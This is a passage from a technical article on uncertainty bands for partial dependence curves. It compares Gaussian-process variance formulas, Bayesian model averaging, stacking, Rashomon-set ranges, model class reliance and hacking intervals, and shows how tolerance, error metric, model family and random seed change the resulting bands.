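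The *bartMachine* package (2013) can plot credible bands for PD curves, and applied researchers use it, for example in *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025).

### Gaussian processes and correlated predictions

In *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) set out to explain automated searches for good hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the number of layers in a neural network. A common search method, Bayesian optimization, fits a second model that predicts the network's error from its settings, and uses those predictions to decide which settings to try next. A PD curve of this second model shows how the predicted error depends on one setting.

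The search concentrates on promising settings, so the second model has little data elsewhere. But the PD curve averages equally over the whole space of settings, so poorly explored regions can distort it.

The second model is often a Gaussian process. For any list of points it gives a predicted mean and variance at each point, and a covariance for each pair. Let $g_i$ be the unknown error at the $i$th of $n$ points, all with the plotted setting fixed at $v$. The height of the PD curve is the average of the $g_i$. The variance of a sum includes every variance once and the covariance of every pair twice, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

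$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i}\text{Var}(g_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(g_i, g_j)\right]$$

If the predictions at two points each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.95. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.5. A prediction that is too high at one point is probably too high at the other, so averaging cancels very little of the error. With 1,000 points and the same correlation between every pair, the correct variance is 0.90, but leaving out the covariances gives 0.001, which makes the band 30 times too narrow. With BART, the analyst doesn't need this formula, because they average each draw's predictions over the rows before taking percentiles.

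In their main experiments, however, Moosbauer and colleagues replaced this formula with the plain average of the variances, which is 1 for the two points. This average is correct only if all the points have the same variance and are perfectly correlated, and otherwise it is too large. For many points with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1, the correct variance is about 0.1, so the band would be about three times too wide.

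Moosbauer and colleagues preferred the plain average because it depends less on the kernel, the function that sets how correlation falls with distance. In an appendix, they compared the two formulas using the negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises a band for missing the true curve and for being wider than necessary. The text and the table contradict each other about which formula gave the more variable scores. The table's column headings are probably swapped, since a wider band should give steadier scores. If so, the full formula had the better average score in five of six settings, including two of the three with the wrong kernel.

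The appendix also explains why the spread of the separate curves for each row cannot replace this calculation. If the model predicts the same value everywhere with a variance of 100, the curves are identical and their spread is zero, even though the prediction is very uncertain.

### Narrower bands in smaller regions

To get more useful curves, Moosbauer and colleagues split the space of settings into regions and draw a PD curve for each. The algorithm splits only on settings other than the plotted one, looking for splits that group points with similar uncertainty along the curve. The user can then look at the region that contains the best configuration found.

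They tested this on neural networks for 35 classification datasets, with 200 trials per search and 30 repetitions. The table compares the curve for the whole space with the curve for the region that, after six splits, contains the best configuration.

| Setting | Reduction in average band width | Reduction at the best value | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 41% | 62% | 20% |
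| Learning rate | 50% | 58% | 18% |
| Maximum dropout | 50% | 62% | 17% |
| Maximum units per layer | 51% | 59% | 25% |
| Momentum | 52% | 58% | 20% |
| Number of layers | 31% | 51% | 14% |
| Weight decay | 36% | 61% | 12% |

In one search, the true curve for the maximum number of units fell, but the curve estimated over the whole space rose. The wide band around the estimated curve indicated that it was unreliable. After six splits, the band was 62% narrower, and Moosbauer and colleagues judged the regional curve reliable.

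The regional curve averages over different settings from the original curve, so a narrower regional band does not mean that the original curve has been estimated more precisely. The gain in the score is better evidence that the regional estimates are more accurate, but it varied widely between datasets. On an artificial function, three splits narrowed the bands by 10–37%, but the score got slightly worse in two of the three cases where the search had been most concentrated.

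This method seems to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. *LUCID* (2026) gives credible intervals for a related quantity, how much a feature matters for individual predictions. It checks intervals at four levels, from 50% to 95%, against known values in five simulated settings. A similar test for PD bands would show whether their stated probabilities are accurate.

### Averaging over different kinds of model

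BART and Gaussian processes each weight models within one family. Bayesian model averaging also assigns probabilities to separate models, such as a regression and a boosting model. If model $k$ has posterior probability $w_k$ and its estimate of the curve's height has mean $m_k$ and standard error $s_k$, the combined estimate is $\bar m = \sum_k w_k m_k$, with variance

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k s_k^2}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (m_k - \bar m)^2}_{\text{between models}}$$

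Suppose two models have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and estimates of 10 and 14, each with a standard error of 1. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2. The within-model variance is 1, and the between-model variance is 0.7 × 1.2² + 0.3 × 2.8² = 3.36. The total variance is 4.36, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.1. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right, so a band from either model alone would be much too narrow.

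*A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) recommends comparing the within-model and between-model terms. The analyst's choice among the probable models matters little when the within-model term is much larger, but it matters a great deal when the between-model term is larger.

The posterior in this example has two humps, one around each estimate. If both models' errors follow a bell curve, the middle 95% runs from 8.2 to 15.4, but values near 12 are less plausible than values near 10 or 14. A shaded band does not show this dip. To build the band, the analyst repeatedly picks a model at random according to the weights and draws a curve from that model's posterior, then takes percentiles of all the curves. *bayesics* (2026) provides software that samples from such mixtures for regression coefficients.

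Equal weights would give a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so the weights barely change the width here. The Rashomon profile's band is much narrower because it leaves out the variance within models and shrinks as models are added. If 14 near-best models had estimates of 10 and six had estimates of 14, the profile's average would also be 11.2, but its band would run only from 10.4 to 12.0.

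The weights themselves can be far from equal even for near-ties. With bell-curve errors, the ratio of two models' likelihoods is roughly the inverse ratio of their typical errors, raised to the power of the number of rows. A model with a 5% larger error is then about 130 times less probable with 100 rows, and about $10^{21}$ times less probable with 1,000. (This is only a rough guide, because the full calculation also depends on each model's complexity and prior.)

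### How the prior changes the weights

A model's weight depends on its marginal likelihood, the average of its likelihood over the parameter values that its prior allows. A prior that allows a wider range of values includes more that fit badly, which lowers the average. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate is probably between −1 and 1. Increasing the scale of its prior from 10 to 100 hardly affects the estimate but divides the model's probability by about 10.

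In the two-model example, such a change to the first model would reduce its weight from 0.70 to 0.19 and move the combined estimate from 11.2 to 13.2, even though neither model's own estimate would change. An analyst who reports a band from model averaging should therefore show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

Near-copies of a model also distort the weights. If every model has the same prior probability, adding an exact copy of the second model lowers the first model's weight from 0.70 to 0.54. Splitting the second model's prior probability between the two copies prevents this, but real AutoML models overlap in ways that are harder to correct.

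### How much averaging helps

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that choosing one model and proceeding as if it had generated the data leads to overconfident conclusions. In their examples, averaging across models gave better predictions for new cases. In a review, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) also cite theoretical support for averaging under a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

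The gains can be small, though. In a comment published with the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, the statistician David Draper examined the tutorial's results for liver disease. Of the patients that model averaging classed as high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for a common selection method and 72% for the single most probable model. The standard errors were 5 to 6 percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Draper suggested that averaging helps most when there are few rows per feature. These comparisons concern predictions, so they do not show how well averaging works for feature-effect curves.

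### When no candidate is right

The probabilities assume that one of the candidates is the true model. Yao and colleagues explain that if none is, the weight still ends up, as the data grow, on the single model whose predicted distribution is closest to the truth. The between-model variance then shrinks to zero, and the band narrows around a curve that may be wrong.

In Ames, the SVM's R² on held-out rows was only 0.002 above the regression's, but by the same rough calculation as before, a gap of that size over 1,000 rows would favour the SVM by several hundred to one. The regression's different curve for very large houses would then almost disappear from the combined band, although a slight advantage in overall prediction is weak evidence about a few unusual houses.

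Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes oil-price forecasts that a Stanford working group produced in 1980 with ten leading economic models. Giving the models equal weight yields a forecast of about $39 for 1986, with a 90% band from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Changing the weights could not have moved the average below the lowest forecast. All ten forecasts used the same main scenario for supply and demand. One of the group's 11 other scenarios resembled what happened, but it had no weight in the band.

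The analyst also cannot include every possible model with an uninformative prior, because the number of unknowns grows much faster than the data. Draper points out that even ten yes-or-no observations have more than 1,000 possible sequences, and a fully general model needs a probability for each. Draper recommends starting with a reasonable model and expanding it in directions the context suggests.

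Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, another way of choosing weights, when the true model is not on the list. Stacking picks the combination of models that best predicts rows left out of training, so it can keep using several models however much data there is. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking approaches the best Bayesian prediction if a true model exists outside the list. The proof does not extend to problems where nobody can specify a true model.

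In the example of the students' marks, models A and B each use one practice test and fit equally well, so with equal priors each has a probability of 0.5. At a first practice mark of 40, their PD curves are at 40 and 25. Model averaging assumes that one of the two models is right, and gives a mean of 32.5 with a between-model standard deviation of 7.5. Stacking also gives each model a weight of 0.5, but it does so because their average predicts all four final marks exactly. An analyst could use stacking weights to draw a band from many models' PD curves. However, the weights are not probabilities that the models are right, so a 95% band would not contain the true curve with 95% probability.

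## Reporting the full range instead of an average

Model averaging and stacking produce an average curve, which can mislead when the direction of an effect differs between models. Suppose 20 models predict bicycle rentals equally well. In ten of them, the PD curve for humidity rises in a straight line from 250 rentals at 20% humidity to 350 at 80%. In the other ten, it falls from 350 to 250. The average curve is flat at 300, so a reader would think humidity makes no difference, although it changes the predicted rentals in all 20 models.

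At 80% humidity, the bootstrap interval for the mean runs from 280 to 320 and contains none of the curves. The curves fall within the interval only at 50% humidity, where they all cross.

There are at least three other ways to display the same set. At each humidity, a percentile band covers the middle 95% of curve heights, and the full range runs from the lowest curve to the highest. A plot of individual curves shows every curve. The table compares the displays at 80% humidity for this set and for a set of 100 models in which 98 curves rise and two fall.

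| Display | Ten rise, ten fall | 98 rise, two fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap interval for the mean | 280 to 320 | 345 to 350 |
| Percentile band | 250 to 350 | 350 only |
| Full range | 250 to 350 | 250 to 350 |
| Individual curves | ten at 250, ten at 350 | two at 250, 98 at 350 |

The percentile band drops the two models in the larger set that differ from the rest, while the full range keeps them. But the full range is identical in both columns, so a reader can't tell whether half the models disagree or only 2%. A flat line at 300 would also fit inside the range, although no model predicts one. Only the individual curves show that there are two opposing groups and how large each is. But hundreds of lines can be hard to tell apart, and we would need experiments to find out whether people read lines or bands more accurately.

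Adding models to a set can widen its range but never narrow it. The range across 20 trained models is therefore a lower limit on the full range, since an equally good model that nobody trained could have a curve outside it. Some methods search for the extremes directly.

### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues developed such a method for feature importance. They define a model's reliance on a feature by how much its error grows when the analyst scrambles that feature across rows:

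$$\text{reliance}(f) = \frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected error of } f}$$

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the error, and 2 means that the error doubles. In the students' marks example, model A copies the mark on practice test 1 and has a mean squared error of 12.5. Pairing each student's practice mark with the other students' exam marks raises the error to 312.5, so model A's reliance on that test is 25. Model B ignores the test, so its reliance is 1.

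Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in the Rashomon set:

$$\left[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \text{reliance}(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \text{reliance}(f)\right]$$

A high lower limit means that every near-best model relies on the feature, while an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy if the upper limit is close to 1.

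Fisher and colleagues trained flexible models to reproduce COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and set the tolerance at about 10% of the error. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, so scrambling these features raised no near-best model's error by more than 56%. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every near-best model therefore relied more on age and criminal history than any did on race and sex. Bootstrap intervals, which account for sampling error, widened the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96. These overlap slightly, so the conclusion is less certain.

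A narrow range of reliance does not mean that the curves agree, because reliance does not measure the direction of an effect. Two models can have the same reliance on humidity even if predictions rise with humidity in one and fall in the other.

### From a Rashomon set to a confidence interval

Fisher and colleagues also proved a general result that works for other summaries of a model. A model with low expected error may do badly on the available data by chance and drop out of the Rashomon set, so the analyst first enlarges the tolerance:

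$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a miss, and $B$ is the largest possible difference between a near-best model's error and the reference model's on any single row. Let $\phi(f)$ be a number that describes a model $f$, such as its prediction for one patient. The analyst finds the lowest and highest $\phi$ among models whose sample error is within $\varepsilon'$ of the reference model's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this interval contains $\phi$ for every model whose expected error is within $\varepsilon$ of the reference model's.

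The proof needs only two models, those with the lowest and highest $\phi$ among the models that are truly near-best. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that each of these two models has at most a $\delta/2$ chance of falling outside the enlarged set. If both are inside, the interval covers every value between their $\phi$ values.

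The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **The analyst fixes the model class and the reference model in advance.** Fisher and colleagues choose both on one part of the data and compute the range on the rest.
- **The loss has a known bound.** Squared error qualifies if the outcomes and predictions stay within a known range.
- **The analyst can calculate $\phi$ exactly for any model.** A PD curve for a whole population fails this condition, because its height depends on the unknown distribution of the other features. One solution is to define the curve as an average over a fixed set of rows, such as those used to choose the class.

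The same reasoning extends the result to a simultaneous band. With 20 grid values there are up to 40 extreme models instead of two, so $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(40/\delta)$. For a 95% band, this increases the added tolerance by only about 35%.

But the added tolerance is large. Suppose the heart researcher could use all 918 patients to compute the interval. The error of a predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so $B$ is 1, and a 95% interval needs an added tolerance of 0.09. Her forest had a Brier score of 0.125, so the enlarged set would include models with scores up to about 0.215, close to the 0.25 that results from assigning every patient a 50% risk. Reducing the added tolerance to 0.005, the gap between her forest and logistic regression, would take about 295,000 patients. Fisher and colleagues call their own related intervals for reliance impractically wide and use the bootstrap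 in their applications.

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives an interval for the best model in the class, and that model may not match the true relation. For an interval to cover the true value, some near-best model must have the same $\phi$ as the true relation. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes this kind of assumption as a hope.

Fisher and colleagues tested what happens when the model class is wrong by fitting linear models to increasingly curved relations. To build intervals for the true relation's reliance on each of two features, they computed the range of reliance in each of 500 bootstrap samples, then took a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper limits. These intervals had proper coverage up to moderate curvature, where ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail. Both failed under strong curvature,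 and larger samples generally made the failures worse. The range-based intervals were more robust but about two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones.

### Hacking intervals

In *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, Coker, Rudin and King (2018) ask whether another honest researcher with the same data could reach a different conclusion by making other reasonable choices. Their hacking interval runs from the lowest to the highest result that such choices could produce. "Hacking" here means ordinary discretion in analysis and does not imply cheating.

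One version lists the permitted choices. In an example from the paper, a researcher predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the nearest data points. Five neighbours fit best and give a prediction of 0.60. Allowing any number from three to seven gives a hacking interval of 0.57 to 0.70.

The other version, a tethered hacking interval, allows any model in a class whose error stays below a threshold. The full range of PD heights across a Rashomon set is one such interval, and so was the range from 29.5 to 35.5 in the students' marks example. In one of the paper's examples, the best model predicted −0.32 for a new point, but other models within the tolerance predicted values from −0.94 to 1.17, so even the sign was uncertain. In another, every support vector machine within a 5% tolerance put a new point in the same category, although the scores ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6.

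With the right tolerance, a tethered hacking interval is also a confidence interval. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood summed over all rows, the range of a coefficient across models within 1.92 of the lowest loss is the standard 95% profile likelihood interval. This interval has approximately the right coverage in large samples if the statistical model is correct. For a linear regression with normally distributed errors, the tolerance allows the total squared error to rise by 3.84 times the noise variance, regardless of the number of rows.

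That makes it possible to compare the 5% rule of Cavus and colleagues with an ordinary confidence interval. A model whose RMSE is 5% above the lowest has a squared error about 10% above the lowest. For one coefficient in a linear regression, the two intervals have about the same width with 37 rows. With 1,000 rows, the range under the 5% rule is roughly five times as wide, and the ratio grows with more data. The range would therefore be a poor estimate of sampling error, but the extra width makes sense if the range is meant to show how much the analyst's choices matter, because another analyst could still choose a model that is 4% worse even with more rows.

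### Ranges for additive models

The extremes are hard to find when a class contains very many models. For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gives a method that lists every near-best tree and finds the lowest and highest reliance among them. If there are too many trees to list, the method uses a sample, which may miss the extremes.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the set for GAMs that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Each feature contributes a step function, and the contributions add up to the log-odds of a yes. The step function is therefore the feature's PD curve on the log-odds scale, apart from a constant.

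Once the edges of the steps are fixed, a model is just a list $\omega$ of step heights. The near-best lists form a convex region, which Zhong and colleagues approximate from the inside with the largest ellipsoid they can find:

$$(\omega - c)^{T} Q\, (\omega - c) \le 1$$

Here $c$ is the centre and $Q$ is a matrix that determines the shape. The algorithm starts with an ellipsoid based on the curvature of the loss around the best model, then enlarges and reshapes it while penalising any part that sticks out of the region. The algorithm took 300 to 1,100 seconds on three datasets. To study simpler models, the analyst can merge neighbouring steps, which amounts to slicing the ellipsoid and takes less than a millisecond.

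The range for the height of step $k$ follows from the geometry:

$$c_k \pm \sqrt{(Q^{-1})_{kk}}$$

Joining these ranges gives a band for the whole curve. The band may be slightly too narrow, because the ellipsoid is meant to lie inside the true region. It also contains curves that no near-best model produces, since the steps cannot all be at their extremes at once.

The second problem matters when someone wants to know which shapes are possible. In a diabetes dataset, one model's curve for blood pressure had a jump at about 60. Zhong and colleagues found a near-best model whose curve decreased throughout. They also tried two ways of removing the jump by editing the steps beside it. Neither edited curve was in the set of near-best models, and the closest curves in the set kept a small jump. A band of separate ranges does not show which shapes are in the set.

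Zhong and colleagues instead report ranges of feature importance and draw sample curves. In the diabetes data, glucose was the most important feature in every model whose loss was within 1% of the lowest. Its curve rose almost steadily in both the model that relied on it least and the model that relied on it most, so the direction of this effect does not depend on which near-best model the analyst picks.

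In an intensive-care dataset, the curve for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, was much less certain. One model's curve dipped sharply near 330. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and the dip appeared in 7,012 of them, or about 70%. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards at the same place. Only about 0.012% of the rows fell in that step, so its height hardly affected the loss. The 70% is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not the probability that the dip is real.

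### Showing the most different curves

Plotting a few curves that disagree strongly is a compromise between a band and hundreds of lines. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) starts with the best model and adds the near-best model whose curves differ most from it, averaged over all features. It then keeps adding the model that differs most, on average, from those already chosen.

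To compare two curves, they introduce the profile disparity index, which is the share of $m$ grid points at which the slopes have different signs:

$$\text{PDI} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{sign of slope}_1(v_i) \ne \text{sign of slope}_2(v_i)\right]$$

In the humidity example, the index is 0 for two rising curves and 1 for a rising and a falling curve. If the models differ only on humidity, the method picks one rising and one falling curve straight away. It would draw the same two curves for the set in which only two of 100 models have falling curves, so the analyst should also report how many models resemble each one.

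Kobylińska and colleagues developed the method for data on 101 adults with hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal form of extreme inflammation. The models predicted whether a patient would survive six months. The best was a random forest with an AUC of 0.81. Five other forests and four gradient boosting models also scored above 0.77. (The paper gives the total, including the best forest, as nine, but it lists ten.) The method selected the best forest and two boosting models.

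The curves from these three models differed most for platelet count and a measure of clotting time, with index values above 50% for both. All three models predicted worse survival at very low platelet counts, where patients can bleed to death. At higher counts the forest's curve soon flattened, while the boosting models' predictions still varied with the count. The boosting models predicted 70–80% survival at normal clotting times and less than 60% when clotting took longer than 40 seconds. Kobylińska and colleagues consider this medically plausible and prefer the boosting models' treatment of clotting time, even though the forest had the higher AUC. The difference in AUC is weak evidence against that choice because the study had so few patients. An AUC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if all 101 patients had been used for testing, and only some of them were.

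They also applied the method to four other medical datasets. The most different pair of selected models had an average index of 0.42 for both COVID-19 and liver disease, 0.37 for diabetes and 0.19 for heart disease. These values reflect more than disagreement about direction, because the index counts a tiny wiggle as much as a large reversal and treats a flat stretch as different from a rising one. In a test with artificial curves, it gave a high value to a step function and a straight line that followed the same trend. Kobylińska and colleagues therefore used the ordinary distance between curves for the heart data, and they acknowledge that the choice of measure and tolerance strongly affects which models the method selects.

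### The objection that ranges are too wide

A full range depends entirely on its most extreme members. Fisher and colleagues point out that the model with the highest reliance may be in the Rashomon set only because it overfits the sample, or may rank highest because its reliance estimate contains the most error. They address this by limiting the complexity of the model class and comparing the ranges at a slightly stricter and a slightly looser tolerance. If the two ranges are nearly the same, the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

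Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* how unstable a range can be in a small dataset. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 rows and found all the near-best decision trees, called the Rashomon set, for each sample. The set's size varied from ten trees to more than 10,000. One feature's importance (where 0 means none) ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that a good model can ignore the feature. In another sample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

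Instead of a range, they propose a distribution. For each of $B$ bootstrap samples, they find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ and the share of its models whose importance is at most $k$. They then average these shares:

$$\widehat{RID}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}_b \text{ with importance} \le k}{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}_b}$$

In simulations, the importance calculated on new datasets from the true relation fell within this distribution's intervals 95% of the time. In a study of HIV-infected cells, the ordinary range for one gene included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so it rarely showed whether the gene mattered. In the distribution, 78.4% of that gene's importance was positive, the highest share of any gene.

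The same calculation could use a curve's height instead of importance. In the humidity example, the distribution of heights at 80% would have peaks at 250 and 350, which neither the average nor the range shows. But the size of each peak depends on how many models of each kind the class contains, so near-copies of the same model would distort it, as they distort a Rashomon profile.

Coker and colleagues avoid such shares because they see no sensible way to assign probabilities to an analyst's choice of method, which may depend on what software is available or what is popular in the field. They report only the limits, which can also strengthen a conclusion. One of their examples is a study of smoking and bone fractures that compared smokers with similar non-smokers and considered every reasonable way of pairing them. As long as at least 30 pairs had different outcomes, the highest possible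 p-value was 0.003.

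## How the choice of models changes the band

When a band covers the full range of the curves, one extra model can move its edge, so the rules for admitting models can matter as much as the curves. An analyst sets those rules before drawing anything, by choosing which model families to train, which hyperparameters and random seeds to try, which rows and metric to use for measuring error, and how large a tolerance to allow.

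### From a 1% tolerance to a 10% tolerance

Suppose an analyst trains six models of bicycle rentals and measures each model's error in two ways on the same test days. Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives extra weight to large misses, while mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss.

| Model | RMSE | MAE | PD height at 25° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, version 1 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 300 |
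| Boosting, version 2 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 306 |
| Boosting, version 3 | 50.4 | 37.9 | 296 |
| Random forest | 51.8 | 36.0 | 284 |
| Neural network | 53.5 | 37.2 | 325 |
| Linear regression | 54.6 | 43.0 | 350 |

The lowest RMSE is 50.0, so a 1% tolerance admits models with an RMSE up to 50.5, and a 10% tolerance admits them up to 55.0. The full range of heights at 25° changes as follows.

| Tolerance | Admitted by RMSE | Range | Admitted by MAE | Range |
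|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | three boosting models | 296 to 306 | forest only | 284 only |
| 5% | boosting and forest | 284 to 306 | forest and network | 284 to 325 |
| 10% | all six | 284 to 350 | all but the regression | 284 to 325 |

With RMSE, going from 1% to 10% doubles the number of models and makes the range more than six times as wide, from 10 rentals to 66. The widening comes in steps. Any tolerance from 0.8% to 3.5% admits the same three boosting models, and most of the extra width appears when the neural network and the regression enter. (The Rashomon profile's interval for the average need not widen in the same way, because adding models also narrows it.)

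The error measure also affects which models are included. At a 5% tolerance, switching from RMSE to MAE removes all three boosting models, including the one with the lowest RMSE.

A percentage tolerance can also be much looser or stricter than it looks. In a benchmark from *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026), the best model for one dataset classified 99.56% of rows correctly. A tolerance of 1% of that score admits models with 98.56% accuracy, which make more than three times as many mistakes. A tolerance set as a percentage of the error becomes very strict when the best model makes almost no errors. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicted a small artificial dataset perfectly, so a tolerance of 5% of its error could admit only other perfect models.

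### Searching across model families

Most methods for finding a Rashomon set search only one model family, such as small decision trees. Ewald and colleagues search several at once. They named their sets by combining "Rashomon" with CASH, short for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization.

They drew 8,000 random configurations each for gradient boosting, neural networks, support vector machines, elastic nets (linear models with a penalty on large coefficients) and one or two kinds of decision tree. This gave 40,000 to 48,000 candidate models per dataset. A candidate qualified if its error was within 5% of the lowest.

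Training that many models is slow, so the researchers designed an algorithm that trains only some of them. A Gaussian process predicts the error of each untrained configuration, with an interval around the prediction. The cut-off is also uncertain because it depends on the lowest error, which is still unknown. The algorithm therefore tracks the configurations that might be the best and those that might fall on either side of the cut-off. It then trains whichever configuration would most reduce the uncertainty about these two groups. In tests where the researchers had already computed every candidate's error, the algorithm identified the configurations within the cut-off more accurately on average than random search or a search for the single best model.

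The table shows how many members it found in each family.

| Dataset | Boosting | Neural networks | Elastic nets | Support vector machines | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 346 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 130 | 234 | 0 | 0 |
| Car evaluation | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 297 | 9 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| COMPAS, yes-or-no features | 178 | 66 | 22 | 20 | 52 |
| FICO credit | 288 | 2 | 33 | 6 | 10 |
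| German credit | 154 | 7 | 61 | 135 | 0 |
| Monk 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 328 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

In three of the nine datasets, only one family of models qualified. For the bike-sharing data that family was boosting, so a band would show only how boosting models differ from each other, even though the search covered every family. The two versions of the COMPAS data have quite different sets of qualifying models, so how an analyst prepares the features can affect which families qualify.

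The number of models from each family doesn't show which family is right, because it depends partly on how many configurations the algorithm trained in that family. An average that weighted all 338 models of the second COMPAS dataset equally would give boosting just over half the weight. In German credit, boosting is the most common family, but the best model is an elastic net.

Restricting the search to one family can cause a worse problem, because the best model in that family may be poor. On Monk 2, an artificial dataset that a neural network predicted perfectly, some of the near-best decision trees had Brier scores worse than the 0.235 an analyst could get by giving every row the same probability. These trees were useless as predictors, so an analyst would learn little about the data from a band of their curves.

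The choice of model family also changes how much the models rely on each feature. In most of the near-best trees for the COMPAS data, one yes-or-no feature about prior offences was either almost irrelevant or almost the most important. In most models from the set with several families, that feature was between 25% and 60% as important as the top feature.

Even a wide search misses some good models. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with linear models of two correlated features. Changing an elastic net's settings produces only a limited set of coefficient pairs, and many other pairs fit the data nearly as well. The range from retrained models can therefore be narrower than the range from searching the coefficients directly, as Fisher and colleagues do. Ewald and colleagues also widened some hyperparameter ranges because the best settings might otherwise have been outside them.

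They did not test other tolerances. They expect a very small tolerance to leave only one family more often, and a larger one to include families that might disagree more.

### Two AutoML programs on the same data

Many analysts leave these choices to an AutoML program. Woźnica and colleagues ran two such programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Each program had four training runs per dataset, with two hours for each run. The researchers built Rashomon sets using six error measures and seven tolerances, from 1% to 25% of the best score.

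AutoGluon's best model had higher accuracy than H2O's in 24 datasets, but H2O's had higher recall (the share of positive cases that a model finds) in 25. If an analyst pooled both programs' models, changing the measure would often change the best model, and so the cut-off.

Raising the tolerance also changed the mix of model families in H2O's near-best sets, while the mix in AutoGluon's stayed about the same. With AUC as the measure, neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at a 1% tolerance and 29.9% at 15%.

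To measure how much the explanations varied, the researchers found the feature that was among the most important in the largest share of near-best models, then subtracted that share from one. The score is 0 if every model has the same feature near the top, and 0.6 if the most widely shared feature is near the top in 40% of models. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's scores were close to zero for most datasets. H2O's were higher and more variable, and the gap remained at larger tolerances. Predictions also varied more among H2O's near-best models, although there were fewer of them.

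Woźnica and colleagues conclude that the two programs differ structurally, but they did not compare them under the same conditions. They limited H2O to 20 models because larger runs exhausted the computer's memory, and they measured feature importance differently in the two programs. AutoGluon also trained models on other models' predictions, which would probably make its sets more alike. Still, the result suggests that the bands of Cavus and colleagues, who used only H2O, might look different with another program.

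This benchmark and the studies of seeds and genes below measured predictions or feature importance, not the width of a band around a feature-effect curve, so their evidence about bands is indirect.

### Changing only the random seed

Training a neural network involves chance even when the data and settings are fixed. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of it:

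- the random weights that a network starts with
- the order in which it sees the training rows
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting

For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source, and another 100 in which all three sources varied. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of rows the network processes between updates), and applied ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

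On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement. In a dataset of spoken letters, for example, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points across starting weights and about 1 point across row orders or dropout patterns. Fewer networks therefore came close to the best one, but those that did were more likely to disagree about individual rows and tended to rely on different features. Disagreement was higher even though the study counted a row as disputed if any two networks disagreed about it, which should happen more often in a larger set.

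Even a band from 100 networks could therefore be too narrow if they all have the same starting weights. Varying all three sources gave results close to those from varying the starting weights alone, so the starting weights are the most important to change. For the two image datasets, the differences between sources were smaller, and raising the tolerance had little effect on how much the networks agreed about important features.

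Using more networks also reduced the typical standard error of the estimated share that qualified, from about 10 percentage points with ten networks to about three with 100.

The study also illustrates why the size of the test set matters. One dataset had 1,000 test rows, so the smallest tolerance, 0.1 percentage points, was a single row. If two equally good networks differed on 10% of rows, with one right and the other wrong, the gap between their measured accuracies would vary by about 1 percentage point between test sets of this size. Chance would then largely decide which network qualified.

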